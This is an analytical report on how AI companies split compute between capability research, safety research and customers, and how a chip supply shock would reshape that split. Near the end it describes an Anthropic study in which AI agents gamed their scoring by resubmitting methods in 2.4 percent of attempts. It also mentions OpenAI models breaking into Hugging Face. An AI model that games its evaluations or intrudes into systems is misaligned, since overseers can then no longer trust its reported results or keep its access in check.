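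Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. If the company halves the share of compute for capability research, progress slows to about 71 percent of its former pace, because the pace depends on the square root of the compute. The last milestone arrives about four months late. The same formula gives a rough check on the AI Futures Project's cap. Cutting capability compute from 66 to 15 percent of the total would add about nine months to the 18, slightly less than the year that Larsen and Dean estimate, though the two calculations measure slightly different delays.

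Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety comes without dedicated compute, for example from watching its models in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety.

Gan then imagines a regulator who wants to reduce the danger as much as possible. The regulator may not take away more than 11.5 percent of the value customers would otherwise get during the 18 months, or delay any milestone by more than a year. The table compares the starting shares with four ways of reallocating them to increase safety research.

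| Who pays | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Modelled risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting shares) | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers, at a constant rate | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers, mostly early, in two stages | 50% | 25.8%, later 5% | 24.2%, later 45% | 52% |
| Customers, mostly early, in twelve stages | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |
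| Capability research, at a constant rate | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

In the second row, safety research has nearly three times as much compute as before. The square root of that increase is about 1.7, but it applies to only half of the learning, so researchers learn about 36 percent faster. Over 18 months, the extra knowledge lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so every milestone arrives on time.

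Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value, because they give up the least valuable uses first. Total compute is growing so fast that they would be back to their original amount in about two months.

At this budget, the timing of the extra safety research matters more than whether its compute comes from customers or from capability research. If the compute comes from customers and the company concentrates the research early in the period, the risk drops from 58 to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Taking the compute from capability research at a constant rate lowers the risk only to 55 percent, and that result assumes that customers can't use the chips left over once capability research ends. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less when compute is taken early, because the company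 has fewer chips then and its models are less useful. This counts against OpenAI's pledge if it meant that most of the promised compute would arrive in the fourth year.

The AI Futures Project objects that a constant cap on capability compute gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Gan, by contrast, finds that the company should make its deepest cuts to capability research at the start, because an early delay postpones every dangerous stage that follows. They disagree because Gan assumes, in the main scenario, that a month of safety work teaches researchers as much at the beginning of the period as at the end. If better models made safety research several times more productive, the case for acting early would be weaker.

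### The 63.5 percent threshold

In Gan's model, moving a chip from capability research to safety research reduces danger by about 25 percent more than moving one from customers, because slower progress also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability. But customers have to wait longer for better models. They may also have to wait longer for more compute, because the company no longer needs capability research after the last milestone and can then use those chips for something else. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays that milestone by about three days.

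The harm from the delay depends on whether the freed chips can serve customers. If customers can use all of them, their share rises to 95 percent of the company's compute, and they lose a lot with each month of delay. Taking the extra safety compute from customers then does less harm than taking it from capability research. If the chips cannot serve customers, as might be true of hardware built for training, the customer share stays at 45 percent. Customers then lose little by waiting, and taking the compute from capability research does less harm. The break-even customer share is 63.5 percent. Above it, the extra compute should come from customers, and below it, capability research should give up some too.

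Gan finds several things that can reverse the answer:

- **How much compute already goes to capability research.** If the share is above 64 percent, capability research should pay whatever happens to the chips later, because losing a few of so many hardly slows it. If the share is below 42 percent, customers should pay.
- **How strongly progress depends on compute.** Capability research should pay if halving its compute slows progress by less than about a fifth. Customers should pay if it slows progress by more than about 45 percent.
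- **How much safety research depends on compute.** If nine tenths of what researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, extra chips add little and extra time adds a lot, so capability research should slow down.
- **What customers lose.** The faster the value of additional compute falls for them, the more it hurts to take away what they have left, and the stronger the case for cutting capability research instead.
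- **How much safety the regulator wants.** Customers can fund a small increase cheaply. Once they have only about 22 percent of the compute left, capability research becomes the cheaper source even if they could use every freed chip.

The threshold stays between 60 and 64 percent whether the period lasts 9, 18 or 36 months.

Gan applies the rule to Anthropic and concludes that the company should fund extra safety research by slowing its capability work, not by rationing customers further. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, above the rule's 64 percent threshold. But not all of that spending was on capability research, so capability research's share could be below the threshold. The imaginary company in the AI Futures Project's example is almost exactly at the threshold, with a share of 64 percent.

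### What the risk figures mean

The 75 percent risk is an assumption, not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's August proposal, which used it "for the sake of example" when explaining how a government might set a monthly limit on risk. In the same example, careful regulation could reduce the risk to around 40 percent. Gan interprets this reduction as the effect of a one-year pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research to match.

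The fall from 75 to 58 percent therefore depends on another assumption, about how productive safety research is. If it is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the risk is about 98 percent at the starting shares and about 97 percent after almost the same reallocation. If the danger continues after the last milestone instead of ending there, the risk can stay above 99 percent. Someone who thinks safety research achieves little can't use the model to decide whether to fund it.

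The comparison between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research depends less on the assumed starting risk. When Gan starts from a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, early safety research using compute taken from customers lowers it to 14 percent, and the threshold remains at 63.5. People who disagree about the size of the danger could still agree about which of the two should give up compute, provided they agree about how productive safety research is and how much customers value their compute.

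Gan also considers a regulator that has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety work does nothing for capability, the fixed shares left the risk within 0.3 percentage points of the best choice the regulator could have made with full knowledge, across ten versions of the model. The gap grows to almost 6 points, even at the smallest budget, if safety compute also advances capability at a fifth of the rate of ordinary capability research. Customers then lose less from extra safety work than the regulator expected, so the company could have done more of it.

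This regulator therefore benefits more from knowing how much safety research also makes models more capable than from knowing how productive that research is. VCAD would provide only part of the information about capability gains. The random sample of projects in each report might help auditors estimate the rest, but it excludes capability research, which is where the strict definition would put most of the mixed projects.

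## How a deeper supply shock would divide the remaining compute

AI companies ran short of chips in 2023 and 2026 because demand outgrew supply, even though supply was growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. In a supply shock, the usable stock would shrink, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan, an earthquake or a long power failure. AI has not yet had such a shock, so everything below about who would lose what is inferred from arithmetic and from how people behaved in milder shortages.

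If chip production halted, an AI company's installed chips would keep working, so the halt alone would not take away, say, 40 percent of its usable capacity for a year. But it would hurt a company that planned to grow. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. If a company on that path started with 100 units and received no new chips for a year, it would have 100 units instead of 400. Its managers would have to drop any plans they had made for the other 300.

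One year may be too short if a war causes the shock. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a much more pessimistic one, in which world microprocessor output falls to the level of the early 2000s for about 15 years.

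### Sixty units instead of a hundred

Before the shock, the company divides its 100 units in the same way as the one in Gan's model, with 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. Afterwards it has 60 to divide:

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Change for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 50 | 5 | 45 | |
| Everyone loses 40 percent | 30 | 3 | 27 | −40% |
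| Customers keep everything | 13.6 | 1.4 | 45 | −73% |
| Customers keep everything, safety has a 5 percent share floor | 12 | 3 | 45 | −40% |
| Customers keep everything, safety has a 5-unit quantity floor | 10 | 5 | 45 | 0 |

If customers keep their 45 units, researchers have 15 left of their original 55. If managers divide these in the old ratio of ten to one, safety gets about 1.4 units. Research absorbs the whole loss, so safety loses 73 percent of its compute although the company has lost only 40 percent.

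The damage to research depends on how much of its compute a company used to serve customers before the shock. At Anthropic, that share was at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. If research used all the rest, protecting customers from the shock would cut research compute by 55 percent, and safety research would shrink with it. A company that used 60 percent of its compute for customers would have none left for research.

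Safety could lose even more if managers protect a big training run. Suppose 10 of the 50 capability units go to a run the company refuses to interrupt. Only 5 units then remain for all other research, which used to take 45. Safety's portion is about 0.6 units, a fall of 89 percent.

### How the two kinds of floor behave

A share floor of 5 percent gives the safety team 3 units after the shock. A quantity floor lets it keep all 5, which are now 8.3 percent of the company's compute. The 2 extra units come from capability research.

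The share floor works only if it is a percentage of all compute. Before the shock, safety had 5 of the company's 55 research units, or 9.1 percent. A company could promise to keep that percentage, protect its customers' compute, and then give safety 9.1 percent of the remaining 15 research units. The team would get 1.4 units, the same as with no promise. Anthropic's 6 percent for July is a share of research compute, so a floor based on that figure would have this flaw.

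A quantity floor gives a team more than a share floor only when total compute is below its level on the day of the promise. If a company has 100 units that day and grows to 400 before the shock, a team with 5 percent has 20 units. A 40 percent loss leaves the company with 240. The share floor then guarantees the team 12 units, while the quantity floor guarantees the original 5, a quarter of what the team was using before the shock.

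OpenAI's pledge shows how quickly this can happen. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 stock is 20,000, which was only 1.2 percent of the total by the end of 2025. After a 40 percent shock it would be 2 percent. (The true figures could be higher if the pledge also covered chips still on order.)

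A company could combine the two floors by guaranteeing its safety team either 5 percent of current compute or the amount the team used the year before, whichever is larger. The team's compute would then grow with the company's, and in the 240-unit case it would keep all 20 units. Managers would probably want an exception for a very deep shock, because a company that lost 95 percent of its compute would have to give the safety team everything it had left.

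### What a company would protect

Without a floor, managers would have to choose between customers and research. CNAS says they could tighten customers' usage limits, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse product. In the mild shortage of spring 2026, Anthropic did not give customers absolute priority, since it tightened their limits at peak hours while still spending most of its compute budget on work other than serving them.

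A 40 percent loss of compute would put revenue from customers at greater risk. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 80 percent of it from businesses that pay by usage. Many of these customers can use less or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's own compute bills are largely fixed, and it has been trying to move customers onto non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Customers on these contracts would presumably insist on the service they had paid for, while a safety team has no contract guaranteeing it compute.

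However, if a shock affected the whole industry, customers would have few other places to go. A company could raise its prices and perhaps earn as much as before from fewer chips. This would make it easier to keep some chips for research, but each chip serving customers would also become more profitable, so using a chip for research would cost the company more in lost sales.

Competition would push managers to protect capability research. An equal loss of 40 percent at every company would not by itself give any of them a lead, but the losses would probably be uneven. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from competitors that might put their own needs first. A company that lost more than its rivals would want to protect its next model above all. Capability teams also tend to have more powerful supporters than safety teams. OpenAI executives were refusing the Superalignment team's requests for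 flex compute even before any shock, and such spare capacity would disappear first.

The most likely result is probably a mixture, in which customers face tighter limits, one large training run continues and other research shrinks. If customers lose a fifth of their compute, they keep 36 units and research gets 24. On these guesses, safety gets 2.2 units if all research shrinks evenly, a loss of 56 percent, or 1.6 units if a 10-unit training run continues untouched, a loss of 69 percent. Safety might fare better if the shock followed an accident with an AI system rather than an earthquake, because the accident would give managers a reason to prioritize safety work. OpenAI gave safety projects priority after its models broke into Hugging Face.

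### Who outside the companies would lose access first

The biggest AI companies could pass part of their loss on to everyone else. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and the five leading developers have 50 of them, about the upper end of their estimated share at the end of 2025. If the total falls to 60 and they outbid others to keep their 50, everyone else drops from 50 units to 10, a loss of 80 percent. This is an extreme case, because many other users can also pay. Small academic and non-profit renters would be among the least able to compete.

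The losses would arrive at different times:

| Group | Likely first effect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that rent chips on demand | No chips, or much higher prices | Days or weeks |
| Evaluators who use a developer's service | Tighter usage limits | Days or weeks |
| Safety teams inside companies | Refused requests, then a smaller budget | Within about three months |
| Evaluators of unreleased models | Later access or a shorter test | At the next release |
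| University groups with grants, credits or fixed contracts | A renewal that buys less, or no renewal | Months to two years |
| University groups with their own servers | No affordable replacement | Several years |

Groups that rent on demand would lose access first, as they did in early 2026, because no provider has promised them capacity. CNAS points out that long contracts tie up so much chip and memory manufacturing capacity that some of it is unavailable at any price. A grant or donated compute credits would protect a university group only until they ran out, and a donor with no spare servers might not renew them.

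University groups with their own servers and users of public machines would keep their access longest. A shortage would affect public machines mainly when a government has to buy the next one. But the used hardware that might have replaced old servers would also become scarcer. Meta has already decided to run some older data centres for longer than planned because it can't get enough new servers.

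American public funding would do little to soften a shock. According to CNAS, Congress approved $30 million to continue the NAIRR programme through the 2026 fiscal year, while the largest cloud companies were investing about $690 billion. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, $30 million would rent about 1,450 H100s for a year, or half as many if the price doubled. CNAS wants Congress to increase the budget so that rising prices don't shut researchers out.

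For evaluators, a usage limit can do as much harm as a price rise. If an evaluation has an agent attempt each of 100 tasks eight times, and each attempt lasts an hour, the whole test takes eight hours when the developer allows 100 attempts at once. If the developer allows only two at once, it takes nearly 17 days, too long for an evaluator who has two weeks before a release. Later in the shock, evaluators might have fewer models to test because companies with less compute would train fewer, but a company rushing to release a model could also cut the time for testing.

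The chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic shows how hard it is to get back into a queue. Carmakers cancelled chip orders early on because they expected sales to fall. When sales recovered, manufacturers had given the capacity to others, and cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. CNAS puts the industry's losses in 2021 at an estimated $210 billion. A university that let a contract lapse during a dip in prices, such as the one in November 2026, could make the same mistake. The pandemic shortage ended in a glut, partly because customers had ordered twice to be sure of getting chips. If AI companies also ordered twice, small renters might eventually get cheap hardware, though probably after grants made during the shortage had ended.

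### Government powers to direct compute

An American law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, could override these rationing rules. Title I lets the president require companies to fulfil certain government contracts before any others. The president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The power may extend beyond chips to time in a data centre, because E&E News' *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid* describes the Act as covering services and facilities as well as materials.

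In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (2024), the lawyer Joel Dodge argued that the government could use the Act to build a public cloud for research. Dodge proposed that the government put its own GPU orders ahead of other buyers' and pay for them from the Act's fund, which could hold up to $750 million. At the 2023 price of around $42,000 per H100, including the server, a full fund would have bought nearly 18,000 chips, more than three times as many as Isambard-AI has. Dodge acknowledged that government purchases of scarce chips could displace other important uses.

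Safety research could be one of those uses. If the government claimed 5 of the company's remaining 60 units and customers kept their 45, research would have 10 units, including about 0.9 for safety. The Act would help safety researchers only if officials reserved compute for them or let them use a public cloud.

Officials have more often used the Act for weapons, energy, minerals and medical supplies. It also came up in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the AI company Anthropic an ultimatum, according to *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected to unchecked government use of AI. In a war over Taiwan, the armed forces would probably have a stronger claim on compute than alignment researchers would.

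The government's power to put its own orders first may also weaken. As of August 2026, most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 would extend it for five years but limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A large chip shock might qualify if the president declared an emergency, but an ordinary shortage would not.

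The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), issued in August, already sets out how the department's contractors, who run most of the national laboratories, learn that they may use priority orders. On 8 October the department's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, the part of the Act that pays for new production. So at least Title III money was still available after the expiry date.

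### Whether slower capability research would make up for the loss

A shock would also take compute from capability research, which could give safety researchers more time. If progress scales with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50 units to 13.6 would slow it to about 52 percent of its former speed, so it would make about six months' progress during the year of the shock.

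The extra time may not help much if safety research slows by the same amount. With 1.4 units instead of 5, and the same square-root rule, safety research also runs at 52 percent, so researchers complete as much safety work for each step in capability as they would have without the shock. They gain only in work that needs no dedicated compute, such as developing theory or observing models already in use. With a quantity floor, however, safety research continues at full speed while capability research, with 10 units, makes a little over five months' progress in the year.

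Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager built a model of AI companies racing each other that gives a more general condition. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (capability compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ

Here "safety" means the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster. A and B are constants, α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. When the companies are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

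The reason is visible in the formulas. If a company cuts both kinds of compute to a fraction c of their former level, it multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). The table applies this to the 60-unit company, with α and β both set at 0.5:

| Difficulty of making capable systems safe | Everyone loses 40 percent | Customers keep everything | Customers keep everything, safety keeps 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
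| Rises slowly (θ = 0.5) | Odds fall 12% | Odds fall 28% | Odds rise 50% |
| Rises in step with performance (θ = 1) | No change | No change | Odds rise 124% |
| Rises quickly (θ = 2) | Odds rise 29% | Odds rise 91% | Odds rise 400% |

The percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured θ, but they show what the disagreement is about. Someone who thinks more capable systems are much harder to control should expect a supply shock to make AI safer even if the remaining compute is badly divided. Jensen and colleagues think a considerable trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki argues instead that alignment has advanced together with general AI progress. If better models make safety easier, θ is negative, and a quantity floor would not fully make up for slower capability research.

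The formulas also treat the race as a single contest, but the shock lasts only a year. When capacity returned, companies could resume their large training runs within months. If managers had cut a safety team's budget to 1.4 units, the team might have to argue for its old share again, and replacing any researchers who had left would take time.

War could use up the extra time in other ways. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that if, during a conflict, leaders came to see advanced AI as decisive, they might attack data centres and start secret projects, leaving "little room for safety research". The post adds that enough mutual sabotage could delay very advanced AI considerably, and calls for people with more expertise to model such a conflict properly.

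A government might also concentrate the surviving chips in one company. In the scenario *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, American leaders give a fictional company its rivals' compute, leaving it with 2.5 times as much as before. Jensen and colleagues find that a big enough advantage for one company can make a disaster very unlikely, because the leader can put a lot of resources into safety and still win the race. But a smaller advantage can make a disaster more likely. Their model does not show whether a factor of 2.5 would be big enough, and a leader with a secure lead could also use the extra chips to go faster.

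### Cheap experiments and idle chips

Some safety work needs so little compute that a shock would hardly affect it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that testing a model for dangerous abilities could cost a company about $25 million, or about 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more that training a future flagship model might cost. People at AI companies told the author that most of the burden would be complexity and staff. The estimate relies partly on an outdated budget of $5 million a year for METR, which has now raised $71 million in six months. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, testing would cost only about 1 percent as much as training.

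Companies would probably keep running cheap tests, because managers would save almost nothing by cutting them. A low price protects outside groups less, because a group with no cloud budget can't pay even a small bill, and a group without a contract may find no chips to rent. Cheap tests also don't replace experiments that involve training several large models.

A shock might also leave some chips idle. A company with 60 percent of its hardware might not have enough connected chips in one place for its next training run, and could lend the idle ones to safety researchers until it did. These loans would suit short experiments that can stop at any time. Lending to the company's own safety team would be easiest, because the company would keep control of the chips and the team could keep studying unreleased models.

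Chips unsuitable for a large training run can usually still serve customers. When OpenAI cut the GPUs for its Astra models in August 2026, it gave more to other models. Idle hardware would be even rarer in a shock, with customers waiting and prices rising. Companies are more likely to have chips to lend in a glut, when safety researchers need them less. In a shock, the best chips to lend would be old ones that no longer run the company's products well, which is roughly what the Superalignment team reportedly got.

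### Automated safety researchers

In 2023, a safety team that lost its chips still had people to do research. By 2026, AI agents were doing part of that research, and they can't work without compute. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026 (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), is the clearest example. In it, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, following hidden instructions and agreeing with a user's false beliefs.

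Five agents worked on each problem at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged its general abilities. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

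For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents hadn't been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and luck helped the agents because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also found cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method to try for a better score.

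The experiments were cheap. The agents tried 1,601 methods at half an hour each, or about 800 hours on an H200. That would cost roughly $5,200 at the late-November rental price of $6.53 an hour, excluding scoring and the agents' own inference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Even if a shock made inference ten times as expensive, an agent would cost less than a third as much per hour as a person.

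A small reserve of compute would therefore support much more safety research now than in 2023. But a team would also lose more in a shock, because losing compute would reduce its labour as well as its experiments. Suppose agents do half of a team's work and people do the rest. If the team loses 73 percent of its compute and cuts its agents in proportion, it keeps only 64 percent of its labour and 27 percent of its compute for experiments. Capability teams would be in the same position and would want the same chips for their own agents.

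People might not be able to make up for the lost compute quickly. When Chen and colleagues started some agents from human researchers' ideas, those agents did no better than others that chose their own direction. The agents were working on problems with clear scores, where they could learn from hundreds of quick attempts. People are probably harder to replace where nobody yet knows how to measure success, and a shock would make their judgement about which experiments to run more valuable.

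A deeper shock would most hurt research on the hardest problems. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. If each attempt took 48 hours of chip time instead of half an hour, the 800 hours that covered 1,601 methods would cover about 17. Chen and colleagues worry that this need for long runs could make alignment fall behind capability even without a shock, because capability researchers get feedback more easily.

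Work on the newest models also takes more than a single chip. In an early trial, the older and slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the behaviour of an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 sets of training data. The model trained on the best set scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. A university could repeat the small-model experiments with one rented H200, but only Anthropic could run this trial, because it needed an unreleased model and enough hardware to retrain it repeatedly. After a supply shock, such work would have to compete directly with capability research for the remaining compute.
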